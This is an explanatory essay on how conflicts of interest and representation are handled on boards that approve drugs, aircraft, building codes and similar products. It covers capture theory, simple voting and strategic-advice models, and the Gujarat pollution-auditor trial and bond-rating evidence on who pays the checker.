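# Conflicts of interest and representation on boards that approve high-risk technologies

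## What approval boards do and how members' interests are handled

An approval board is any committee, certifier or auditor that decides, or heavily influences, whether a company may sell or use a product. Such boards review drugs, medical devices, aircraft and building products, and governments and AI developers are now setting up similar arrangements for advanced AI systems. People who understand a heart valve or a flight-control system well enough to judge it have often worked for the company that makes it, advised one of its competitors, or funded their laboratories with industry money. Excluding everyone with such ties may leave a board without competent members, but without any limits, the people who gain from a decision may end up making it. Most rules about who may sit on a board, who pays it and who appoints its members are meant to address this problem.

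### Five kinds of body

Approval boards take at least five forms, which differ in what they decide and in who does the work.

An expert advisory committee gives an opinion, and a regulator makes the decision. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consults some 30 committees of outside specialists, who often vote on whether it should approve a drug, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

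A code-writing committee writes the technical rules that products and buildings must later satisfy, rather than judging individual products. One vote can therefore open or close a market to a whole class of them. The International Code Council (ICC) is an association whose model building codes many US states and cities adopt as law. Under its rules of procedure, *CP#28-05* (2005, revised 2019), the ICC's board appoints the committees, regulators fill at least a third of the seats, and government officials and honorary members decide the final text by majority vote.

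Certifiers are organisations, often commercial ones, that check products against rules written by others. Many work on an applicant-pays basis, meaning the company seeking approval chooses the certifier and pays its fee. The European Union's notified bodies are an example. Each is designated by a member state to assess certain products before they reach the market, according to the European Commission's *Notified Bodies*. A manufacturer may use any notified body in the EU, according to *Notified Bodies and Conformity assessment*, training material from EUPATI, a European patients' academy. Medtech Insight's *European Commission Publishes Links To Notified Bodies’ Medtech Fees* reported on an official list of links to the fees of 49 notified bodies.

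Regulators sometimes rely on delegated reviewers, who are manufacturers' employees doing safety checks on the regulator's behalf. *Delegated Organizations*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes a programme that authorises companies to carry out tasks they would otherwise have gone to the agency for. The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) traces delegation to whole organisations back to the 1950s, when the industry was expanding rapidly. The FAA had limited resources for certifying small aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and it wanted to use what manufacturers already knew.

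A self-regulatory organisation is a body that an industry funds to set and enforce rules for its own members, often under a government agency. FINRA does this for US brokerage firms, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it.

The harm a biased judgement can do depends a good deal on whether anyone reviews it afterwards. An FDA committee's vote goes to agency staff who have studied the application themselves and may disagree. A notified body's certificate usually lets the manufacturer start selling. Delegated review is harder to classify, because the FAA can in principle recheck any work it has delegated, but it began delegating partly because it lacked the resources to do all the work itself.

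### What counts as an interest

The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009) gives a widely used definition from medicine. A conflict of interest is a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence a professional's judgement about the primary interest, which he or she is there to protect. On an approval board, the primary interest is a sound decision about the product. There are several kinds of secondary interest, and the usual rules catch some far better than others.

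Direct financial interests are the most obvious source of conflict. They include shares, consulting fees and patent royalties, and they need not involve the applicant, since a member who owns stock in a rival firm may gain if the board refuses approval.

Other money goes to a member's employer or organisation. A company may fund a university laboratory or donate to a patient group, and a commercial certifier earns its income from applicants' fees. The National Academies committee was more concerned about payments that raise an individual's own income than about payments that support work at an institution under that institution's oversight. That ranking makes sense for a professor, but less so for an employee of a certification firm, whose salary depends on clients coming back.

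Hopes of future work are harder to detect. FDA committee members must report jobs and contracts under negotiation, according to GAO, but an expert who only hopes that a company will offer work later has nothing to report.

Professional commitment may involve no money. A scientist who has spent a career defending a treatment wants to be proved right, and so does an engineer who drafted a clause. The ICC rules deal with one version of this. A committee member who has proposed a change to the code may not vote on it or join the committee's discussion of it, but may step down from the dais and argue for it from the floor.

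Members may also depend on the appointing authority, the person or office that can appoint and remove them. US agency heads generally have the final say over who joins a federal advisory committee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2023). A member who wants another term has a reason not to displease the appointing authority, and a form listing shares and fees will not show this reason.

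Even so, conflict rules concentrate on money. The National Academies committee defended this focus because money is easier to measure than ambition or friendship, and so easier to regulate fairly. It did not claim that money corrupts more. So every member of a board can comply fully with its financial rules and still have nonfinancial interests to protect.

### A conflict is a risk of bias

None of these interests proves that a member's judgement is biased. A conflict exists whether or not it influences the member, and a member who owns shares in the applicant may vote for the product because it is good. Counting the conflicts on a board therefore does not measure the bias in its decisions.

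Members who learn that they have a conflict of interest often take offence. They reply that money would never affect them, or that critics should judge their decisions rather than their finances. The National Academies committee answered that outsiders can seldom establish a person's motives, and that an investigation thorough enough to try would be slow and intrusive. It added that most people affected by the decisions cannot assess them, and that those who can may do so only after the damage has occurred. Members' confidence in their own impartiality is also weak evidence. In *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, a review prepared for the World Health Organization, Boyd and Bero (2006) reported that researchers recognise the general risks of conflicts of interest but not the risks in their own case.

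Conflicts also vary in severity, which the National Academies committee judged by the likelihood of undue influence and the harm that could follow. Likelihood rises with the value of the interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the member's discretion. Harm depends on what is at stake, how many people the decision affects, and whether anyone independent reviews it. By those criteria, a modest shareholding is less serious for one of a dozen advisers, whose vote the agency can overrule, than for a reviewer who alone approves part of an aircraft. Value is the least reliable of these measures when it is low, because small gifts can influence decisions without the recipient noticing.

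US rules add a further category, the appearance issue, which is a tie that could make a member look partial but that the law does not treat as a disqualifying financial interest. A close relationship with one of the parties is an example. The National Academies committee objected to contrasting "actual" with "perceived" conflicts. It argued that every finding of a conflict is a judgement by people who cannot see motives, and that a loose category of appearances lets uninformed suspicion count as a charge. This is a strong objection to codes of conduct that tell professionals to avoid "even the appearance" of a conflict without further guidance. It is weaker against the FDA's use of the term, which mainly determines the legal procedure that applies. The procedure does affect what outsiders can learn. According to GAO, the FDA publishes its permissions for members with financial conflicts,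 but federal regulations generally prevent it from publishing the equivalent permissions for appearance issues.

### The available remedies

Boyd and Bero described a range of responses with public disclosure at one end and recusal at the other. Rules about a board's composition and its funding make the list longer:

- Disclosure: telling the appointing body, or the public, about one's interests.
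- Recusal: a member's withdrawal from a decision because of an interest in it.
- Waiver: formal permission for a member with a conflict to take part, usually because the board needs the expertise.
- Cap on conflicted members: a ceiling on how many people with conflicts may take part, or on how many waivers an agency may grant.
- Balance rule: a limit on the share of seats that any one type of interest may hold.
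- Public seat: a place for someone who speaks for patients, consumers or the public. Its counterpart is the industry seat, for someone who speaks openly for the regulated industry.
- Cooling-off period: a fixed time that must pass before a person moves between a company and the body that judges its products.
- Separating the payer from the choice of checker: the applicant still pays, but somebody else, such as the regulator, picks who does the checking.

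A waiver lets a member stay who would otherwise have to withdraw. US agencies may grant one if the interest is too small to affect the member's integrity or if the need for the member outweighs the conflict. For example, GAO reports that in January 2025 the FDA gave a waiver to a committee member who held stock worth between $25,000 and $50,000 in two competing firms. Congress capped the number of FDA waivers in 2007 and removed the cap in 2012.

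Disclosure is the most common of these measures, but it does not remove the interest. Boyd and Bero pointed out that studies with declared industry sponsorship still lean towards the sponsor. Disclosure can even permit participation: the ICC rules oblige a committee member to withdraw from a matter in which the member has an *undisclosed* financial, business or property interest, so a member who declares the interest may stay and vote. Declarations also need checking, and FDA officials told GAO that they rely on members' own reports because they regard other sources as unreliable or not directly relevant.

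Balance rules allow members to have interests but limit how many may share the same one. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that write many US technical standards. Under the customary test in ANSI (2025), no interest category should hold more than a third of the seats on a committee for a safety standard, or a majority on any other committee. Committees usually classify members by the business of their employer or sponsor, and must consider at least three categories: producers, users and general interest. Because the test depends on this classification, a committee can pass it even if firms in different categories want the same thing. No one has to test for dominance by a single interest unless an affected party complains in writing. *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) found no accepted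 definition of balance across standards bodies generally, and sometimes dramatic differences in how they apply it.

Certifiers have a conflict of interest because the applicants they assess pay them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), which governs medical devices, requires a notified body to be independent of the manufacturer whose device it assesses and of anyone else with an interest in that device. Yet the manufacturer chooses and pays the body. Recusal doesn't help, because the whole firm has the interest, and rules that balance seats among different interests don't apply, because there are no seats to divide. The direct remedy is to have someone other than the applicant choose the certifier.

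### Independence and representation

Independent board members have no stake in the outcome, while representative members openly hold one on behalf of a group. People often want both independence and representation from a board and describe either as "balanced" or "impartial", but they require different members and different rules.

US law makes the distinction a matter of legal status. *Federal Advisory Committee Appointments* (Glynn, 2005), a memorandum from the US Office of Government Ethics, separates two types of committee member. Special government employees are temporary officials who give the government their own best judgement and are subject to conflict-of-interest law. Representatives speak for an industry, a trade union, an environmental group or another recognisable group. The Congressional Research Service notes that agencies do not review representatives for conflicts at all.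 This makes sense because representatives are appointed to speak for an interest.

An agency can avoid the conflict review by calling an expert a representative. In 2004 GAO reported that at least three agencies were still appointing most or all of their committee members as representatives, even when they wanted advice on behalf of the government. Glynn told agencies never to use the label to spare members the ethics rules, and listed signs that someone is a real representative, such as the outside group having a large part in choosing the person, or the person consulting the group regularly during the committee's work. The word "represent" in the law that sets up a committee does not prove that a member is a representative, because legislators sometimes use it loosely when they mean that a member should have a certain background.

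The case for having both types on one board is that they know different things. An independent statistician can say whether trial data support a company's claim, while patients can help say whether they would accept a given risk for a given benefit. Builders know things about what workers can do on a building site that a fire scientist may not. The Federal Advisory Committee Act accordingly requires committees to be "fairly balanced" in their points of view, and in 2008 GAO referred to committees that are both free from conflicts of interest and balanced as a whole.

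When an industry representative's stake is disclosed, colleagues can discount what the representative says, but if the representative has a vote, it still counts as much as anyone else's. According to GAO, the two FDA committees that review opioids deal with this by giving a vote to the consumer representative but not to the industry representative. If a board is made up entirely of representatives, its decisions can also become negotiations, in which the number of seats each group holds matters more than the quality of the evidence. This gives an advantage to blocs of members who vote together because they share an interest or a sponsor, and groups that cannot afford to send anyone lose out.

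### What each kind of evidence can establish

When Boyd and Bero searched the literature in 2006, they found no systematic review of conflict-of-interest policies and no empirical study of how organisations enforced them. Researchers and public inquiries have since produced much more evidence, using methods that miss different things.

Theoretical models show how a minority with a stake in the outcome could change a board's decision, given assumptions about what the members know and want, but they don't show how often this happens. Researchers can test cause and effect more directly with experiments that randomly assign people to different disclosure or payment rules and compare the results. Many of these experiments use simplified tasks and small stakes, so applying their findings to a drug committee requires some justification.

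Voting records cover actual decisions by board members, but the members' interests were not randomly assigned. A specialist who consults for a company may vote for its drug because of the fees, or may have taken the consulting work because they already believed in the drug, and the voting record doesn't show which. Membership and payment records without data on votes or outcomes show only that a group had the opportunity to influence a board.

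Official inquiries can often compel documents and testimony, and so reconstruct how a particular approval went wrong, sometimes down to a single email. But governments usually order inquiries after a disaster, and the findings leave out boards whose members had similar ties but whose decisions turned out well.

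## How an interested member can change a board's decision: the theory

Most arguments about biased approval boards draw on an older debate among economists about capture, where a regulator gradually comes to serve the industry it regulates. That debate explains why an industry would try to influence a board, but it is less useful for understanding how one or a few members could change a particular decision. Understanding that requires examining votes, advice, drafting, fees, appointments and shared habits of thought.

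### The capture argument and the demand for proof

The economist Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He wrote that a government can offer an industry cash, barriers to new competitors, restrictions on substitute products, and fixed prices. Firms often prefer barriers over cash because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. Such favours cost the rest of the community more than the industry gains, so an informed majority ought to reject them. But each consumer usually loses too little to make investigating worthwhile, while each firm gains enough to justify lobbying and campaign contributions. Stigler drew here on the economist Mancur Olson. A compact group of producers can organise more easily than a scattered public, as the economics publication ProMarket (2021) explained.

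Stigler's study of truck weights comes closest to the work of an approval board because it concerns a technical limit. By the early 1930s every US state restricted the size and weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railways. Stigler expected states to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where rail journeys were long (so trucks competed less), and where the roads were good. The limits broadly followed this pattern, and the three factors accounted for about half the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana favoured the railways more openly. They let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and therefore competed with the railway, a difference with no obvious engineering reason.

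Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. Readers still came to identify the article with the idea. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket praised the article but listed overclaiming as its first weakness. Some of Stigler's evidence was thin. When he tried to explain which states licensed barbers, nurses and other occupations early, over half of his coefficients were statistically insignificant, as he acknowledged.

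The main reply came from Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They accept that capture happens, but object that scholars and commentators often assert it without proof. Stigler had proposed inferring a policy's true purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss cite the economist Roger Noll's reply that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone looking for winners will find some. In one of their examples, the economist W. Kip Viscusi suggested that large US textile firms had stopped asking for changes to a rule on cotton dust because the cost of compliance now kept out newcomers. Carpenter and Moss note that a rule can also last because of inertia, public support, or the difficulty of passing anything through Congress.

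They define capture as a consistent or repeated shift of regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. To establish it, an investigator must:

- set out an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry;
- show that the industry acted intentionally, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

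Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture instead of calling regulators either "pure" or "captured". Capture is weak if an industry reduces the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off than with none, and strong if the public would be better off with the regulation scrapped or completely replaced. In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is far less common. They also use the term "corrosive capture" for cases in which firms weaken rules or enforcement, whereas Stigler mostly wrote about firms using rules to keep rivals out. Either kind could affect an approval board, which might pass an established firm's product too easily or make a newcomer's approval too hard.

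This test suits accusations against a particular agency, although Carpenter and Moss admit that requiring proof of intent may lead investigators to miss real cases. It is too demanding for designing a board, because an appointing authority can sensibly limit a risk before anyone proves that a firm has exploited it.

### Casting the decisive vote

A single vote changes the result only when the other members are evenly split. Suppose eleven members decide by simple majority whether to adopt a stricter safety rule, and each independently favours it with probability 0.7. The rule needs six votes and passes about 92% of the time. The other ten members split five-five, leaving the decision to the remaining member, about 10% of the time.

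Now suppose four of the seats go to a bloc that always opposes the rule. At least six of the other seven members must then support it for it to pass. The probability that exactly six do is 7 × 0.7⁶ × 0.3, or 0.247, and the probability that all seven do is 0.7⁷, or 0.082. The rule therefore passes about 33% of the time, even though the bloc holds a minority of seats and the remaining members are as favourable as before.

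| Seats that always oppose | Support needed from the rest | Chance the rule passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 of 11 | 92% |
| 1 | 6 of 10 | 85% |
| 2 | 6 of 9 | 73% |
| 3 | 6 of 8 | 55% |
| 4 | 6 of 7 | 33% |
| 5 | 6 of 6 | 12% |

The first opposing seat lowers the chance by 7 percentage points and the fourth by 22. ANSI customarily limits any single interest to one-third of a safety committee, which would permit three such seats out of eleven. Three opposing seats are enough to reduce a near-certainty to little better than an even chance. If the voting rule required a two-thirds majority for adoption, or eight votes, a bloc of four could veto any proposal.

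Voting as a bloc affects the board's decision even when the sponsor isn't hostile. If the four members follow a sponsor who favours the rule with the same probability of 0.7, the rule passes about 80% of the time. The board has lost three independent opinions, and a mistake by the sponsor now affects four votes.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that members judge independently. Real members read the same evidence and talk to each other, so their votes tend to move together. The bloc matters less when the case for the rule is strong. If each of the other seven members favours the rule with probability 0.9, it passes about 85% of the time despite four fixed opponents. The calculation does not show that the stricter rule is right, or that people from one industry will vote alike. The seats reserved for house builders on US building-code committees are a real case in which to look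 for such effects.

### Shaping what the others hear

An interested member may influence a decision more through advice than through a vote, particularly if the other members know less about the subject. The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In it, an expert who knows the relevant facts sends a message to a decision-maker, who then acts. Sending the message does not directly affect the expert's payoff, and the decision-maker cannot check whether it is true.

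For example, a board might set an exposure limit for a chemical on a scale from 0, the strictest limit under consideration, to 1, the loosest. The board wants the right limit, and the expert, who consults for the manufacturer, wants one looser by a fixed amount b, the bias. The board knows b. In the version of the model that economists call "uniform-quadratic", the right limit is equally likely to lie anywhere on the scale, and each side's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen limit and the one it wants.

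Complete honesty cannot last, because if the board believed exact figures, the expert would add b to the right limit, and the board knows this. Vaguer statements can still be credible. Suppose the expert says only whether the right limit is below or above some cut-off t. If the expert says "below", the board picks the midpoint of the lower range, t/2, and if the expert says "above", it picks the midpoint of the upper range, (1 + t)/2. When the right limit is exactly t, the expert must be indifferent between the two messages, so the limit the expert wants, t + b, must lie halfway between the board's two choices. This gives t = 1/2 − 2b.

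The same condition applies at every boundary when there are more ranges, and it makes each range 4b longer than the one below it. The ranges must fit between 0 and 1, so a message can distinguish N of them only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

With b = 1/20, the left side is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so three is the maximum. The ranges are 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, and 0.47 to 1. With b = 1/4, a quarter of the scale, the left side is exactly 1 for two ranges. It must be below 1, so the expert can convey nothing.

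The range at the strict end is the shortest, because the board can rely more on an expert who speaks against their own interest. A manufacturer's consultant who recommends a very strict limit gives the board quite precise information, but one who recommends a loose limit tells it little.

*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) gives a formula for the board's average squared error: 1/(12N²) + (N² − 1)b²/3. With a bias of b = 1/20 and N = 3 ranges, the error is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 without advice, so even a biased expert is well worth hearing in this case. If the board let the expert choose the limit, the error would be lower still, at b², or 0.0025. Most of the 0.016 error therefore comes from the expert's inability to give credible detail. Jain and Roy observe that a decision-maker who can commit in advance to capping the expert's discretion does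 well when the conflict of interest is small. That result assumes the bias is known and modest, so it is a poor argument for handing approval to the applicant's own consultant.

In the model, the board allows for the expert's bias, so the average limit it sets equals the average right limit. The bias makes the board's decisions less accurate without tilting them towards the manufacturer, contrary to the common picture of a biased adviser. The expert also loses from this inaccuracy, as a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains, and both sides would prefer as many ranges as possible. Advice can tilt a decision only if the listener is unaware of the bias or doesn't fully correct for it. Whether people do correct for a disclosed bias has to be tested by experiment.

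Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found errors in the original proof that equilibria of this kind exist but confirmed the theorem. Its assumptions are a bigger concern when applying it to a board. An equilibrium in which the board ignores the expert also always exists, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee that the two sides will reach the more informative one. Some advisers may also be more candid than self-interest would predict. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a preprint on the honesty of language models, uses the maximum number of ranges possible in any equilibrium of this kind as a benchmark, and treats substantially more ranges as a sign of such candor.

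Boards usually hear from several people and can check one person's account against another's. *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (2021) describes equilibria in which two experts report truthfully. In those equilibria, however, the experts also choose the experiment that suits them best, so a board in that position gets honest answers to questions the experts selected.

Much of what a board sees is documentary evidence rather than unsupported opinion. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts the Crawford-Sobel approach with models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. On a board that fits those models, an interested member would influence the decision by omission, for example by mentioning only the favourable trials. The remedy is then a complete record, whereas a board that fits the Crawford-Sobel model needs a less biased adviser or a second source.

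### Drafting the standard

The person who writes a proposal can influence the outcome without voting on it. Suppose a board measures the strictness of a rule from 0 to 10. The existing rule is at 2, most members prefer 6, and the drafter wants as little change as possible. If the board can only accept or reject the draft, members who prefer 6 will accept a proposal of 3, because it is closer to 6 than the existing rule is. The drafter can therefore limit the change to one point, even though most members wanted four.

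The ICC's rule that a committee member may not vote on their own proposed change does not reduce this advantage. Allowing amendments from the floor can reduce it, since someone can propose 6. But a member has to understand the draft well enough to see what is wrong with it, and technical wording can conceal a commercial purpose. Stigler mentions building-trade unions that used building codes to oppose labour-saving materials, and a clause of that kind may look like an ordinary specification to anyone outside the trade.

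### Repeat business and reappointment

A certifier paid by the applicant has a financial interest in the client's future products as well as the current one. Suppose, for illustration, that a client is worth $500,000 in future fees and a strict decision creates a one-in-five chance of losing that client. The expected cost of being strict is then $100,000. If a lenient decision carries a 1% chance of a $5 million penalty, its expected cost is $50,000, so the certifier can expect to earn more by being lenient. A larger penalty, a higher chance of detection or the staff's professional standards could outweigh that difference. But even a severe penalty may not deter much when regulators seldom trace a failure back to a certificate.

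Letting applicants choose their certifier creates a separate problem, even if certifiers never think about their fees. Honest assessors disagree about borderline products. If each of five certifiers has an independent 30% chance of approving one, an applicant who may try all five has an 83% chance of getting approval. Certifiers who learn of earlier refusals can reduce this chance by examining the product more sceptically. Carpenter and Moss describe a similar practice among banks, some of which choose their markets or legal form to come under the least rigorous regulator. Field experiments have tested how much payment and choice distort judgements.

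Members with no commercial interest may still depend on an appointing authority that has one, or that answers to politicians who do. Stigler argued that politicians who refuse favours to several large industries face opponents whom those industries support. He saw little use in preaching to regulators or those who appoint them. He wrote that reformers who want a different commission would have to change its political support and reward commissioners for something other than serving the industry. Carpenter and Moss add that industries can also use threats, and that a regulator who wants to serve the public may back down for fear of political or legal retaliation.

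An appointing authority can also get the result it wants without pressuring anyone, by choosing members whose honest views already suit it. If it filled the eleven-member board with people who each favour the stricter rule with probability 0.5 instead of 0.7, the rule would pass 50% of the time instead of 92%. This could happen even if every member voted sincerely and had no financial conflicts. A fixed term or protection from dismissal would help shield sitting members from pressure, but it wouldn't prevent this kind of selection and could make its effects last longer.

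### Sharing the industry's outlook

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He predicted that as the commission aged, it would become more inclined to take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have often cited the letter as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it is direct evidence only of what Olney expected, not of what the commission did.

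The mechanism he had in mind is still plausible. The legal scholar James Kwak calls it "cultural capture": people who work closely with an industry absorb its assumptions and vocabulary, and may not notice that their judgement has changed. Carpenter and Moss count this as capture only if firms deliberately set out to shape those ideas and the public suffers as a result. By that definition, a committee of engineers who all trained in the same industry could be consistently too lenient without having been captured, but the products it approved would be no safer. Disclosure forms would not reveal the problem, and recusal would exclude every member.

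### The trade-off between expertise and bias

A simple formula shows when excluding conflicted experts makes a board more accurate, despite the loss of expertise. Suppose a board averages its members' estimates of some quantity, such as the size of a drug's benefit. Each estimate contains a random error, and the conflicted members also lean by the same amount in the same direction. The expected squared error of the average is

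(share conflicted × lean)² + variance/n,

where n is the number of experts and the variance is the square of the standard deviation of their individual errors. Adding experts reduces the second term, because random errors tend to cancel out. It does nothing to the first if the share with conflicts stays the same.

Suppose a board averages the estimates of ten experts whose independent errors have a standard deviation of 3, and four of them are also biased by 2 in the same direction. The expected squared error of the average is (0.4 × 2)² + 9/10, or 1.54. Excluding those four removes the bias but leaves only six estimates to average, which gives an expected squared error of 9/6, or 1.50, so the two boards are almost equally accurate.

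| Lean of the four conflicted experts | Error if all ten stay | Error if the four leave | Effect of exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 1.50 | hurts |
| 2 | 1.54 | 1.50 | helps very slightly |
| 3 | 2.34 | 1.50 | helps |

The break-even lean is about 1.94. It would be about 3.2 if only one of the ten members had a conflict, since that person's lean has little effect on the average. On a board of thirty with twelve conflicted members, it would fall to about 1.1, because averaging the views of the eighteen unconflicted experts already removes most of the random error. Small specialist panels therefore have a better case for granting waivers than large ones, if they cannot find anyone else.

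A board can often replace its conflicted members. If it replaced all four with unconflicted people who were somewhat less expert, with a standard deviation of 4, the error would be 1.18, lower than if it kept the original four at a lean of 2 or left their seats empty. If the board knew how large the lean was, it could instead keep all ten members and subtract the lean from the average, which would reduce the error to 0.90. Conflicts that run in opposite directions may also cancel out, which is part of the case for balance rules. But if every expert shares the industry's outlook, the whole board has the lean, and excluding some members would not remove it.

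The formula leaves out discussion, in which one persuasive member can move the rest, and it treats a yes-or-no vote as an average. It also assumes that conflicted and unconflicted experts are equally skilled, but companies may seek out the best experts as consultants. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Riskind, 2019) found that a US law that effectively excluded conflicted FDA advisers led to a sharp drop in average expertise and an unintended increase in votes for approval. The formula could produce the increase in approval votes only if the excluded advisers had, on balance, leaned against approval, or if their replacements leaned towards it.

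## Experiments on disclosure and on who pays the checker

If certifiers slant their findings to keep clients, they should report more honestly once clients can neither choose nor pay them. Disclosing a bias should protect people who hear biased advice if they correct for biases they know about. Researchers have tested a change in who chooses and pays the checker in a working regulatory system, but they have tested disclosure mostly in laboratories and online, with small sums at stake.

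### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for factories with high pollution potential. Each plant of the type studied in the later trial hired and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions, and reported to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The court tried to limit this conflict of interest by requiring auditors to renew their certification every two years and barring them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors could also lose their certification for a false report.

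These safeguards achieved little. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping some measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Their sample was 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. Random selection put 233 plants under the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

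- Assignment: the researchers picked an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Central payment: the auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool instead of a fee from the plant.
- Back-checks: staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- Pay for accuracy: in the second year only, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

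Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors did not know this might happen. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with the measurements the colleges took at the same plants soon afterwards.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant. In the back-checks, 59% did. Auditors also placed 73% of their particulate readings just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. If the auditors' readings had bunched there because plants cleaned up only as much as the law requires, the back-check readings would have bunched there too.

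Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the back-checks did. The new system cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of auditors' particulate readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of the 34 in the second year), which let Duflo and colleagues test whether the results might be due to more honest firms volunteering for the new system. Comparing each firm with itself, they found that auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new system. A stricter comparison, which also adjusts for the back-check readings, points the same way but is too imprecise to be conclusive on its own.

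Plants under the new system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the comparison group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Much of the overall difference came from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate, to 0.11, but those plants had long records of violations, so their readings were probably genuine.

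The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the plants that cleaned up were mainly the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where they found it below one and a half times the limit. Better information seems to have reduced pollution where the regulator was likely to act on it, so an honest certifier may do little good if nobody penalises a bad product.

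### Which parts of the reform deserve the credit

The trial tested all four parts together because the sample was too small to test each one separately. It therefore cannot show whether auditors became more honest because they no longer depended on the plant for future work, because plants could no longer shop around for an auditor, or because someone might check the auditors' readings.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If auditors receive a fixed fee from a central pool but plants still choose them, a reputation for leniency still brings in work. If a plant cannot choose its auditor but the fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling, the auditor has a reason to invent the readings. Without back-checks, an auditor could take a higher fee and also accept a side payment from the plant. This reasoning is sensible, but the trial did not test it.

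Pay for accuracy started only in the second year, which provides some separate evidence on its effect. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. Reports under the old system showed no such jump. The researchers did not randomise the timing, so some other change at the start of that year could have contributed. The evidence on back-checks is weaker still. Auditors who had recently had a plant unexpectedly back-checked under the old system reported more accurately afterwards.

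Extra income alone is an unlikely explanation, since the same firms behaved differently at different plants. The higher fee may still have helped by giving auditors more to lose if the regulator struck them off.

The central pool also came from money raised for the study, so the trial did not test a permanent levy on plants, which a regulator might need to fund such a system. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution. They warned that these figures rest on strong assumptions and that the effects could fade over a longer period, for example if back-checkers began colluding with auditors.

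Gujarat later changed its audit scheme in response to the findings, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). National audit rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) adopt part of the package. They require random assignment and bar auditors from having financial or family ties to the project, but they leave the amount and method of payment to later guidelines. They also list, among an auditor's duties, audits that the project's owner assigns, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. India could apply these rules in full and still let companies pay their auditors directly, so the trial's results don't show how the national scheme will perform.

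The trial is most relevant to applicant-pays certifiers who test a product against a fixed limit. A second laboratory can repeat a fire test or an electrical safety measurement, much as the colleges repeated the pollution readings. A drug committee weighing a small benefit against a rare harm produces no reading to repeat, and its members do not usually depend on the applicant for their next appointment. Random assignment would also cost more where a checker needs months to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. Because reporting in Gujarat was so poor before the trial, the same reform might achieve less among certifiers who already do most of their work properly.

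### Charging the companies that issue bonds

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Their main business model is issuer-pays, a version of applicant-pays in which the company that issues a bond pays the agency to rate it. Agencies used to charge investors instead. Moody's switched to charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched from charging investors to charging issuers. Moody's already charged issuers, so the period before S&P's switch served as a natural experiment, meaning a real event that separates groups much as an experimenter might. S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's during that period. After the switch, S&P's ratings rose until they no longer differed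 from Moody's.

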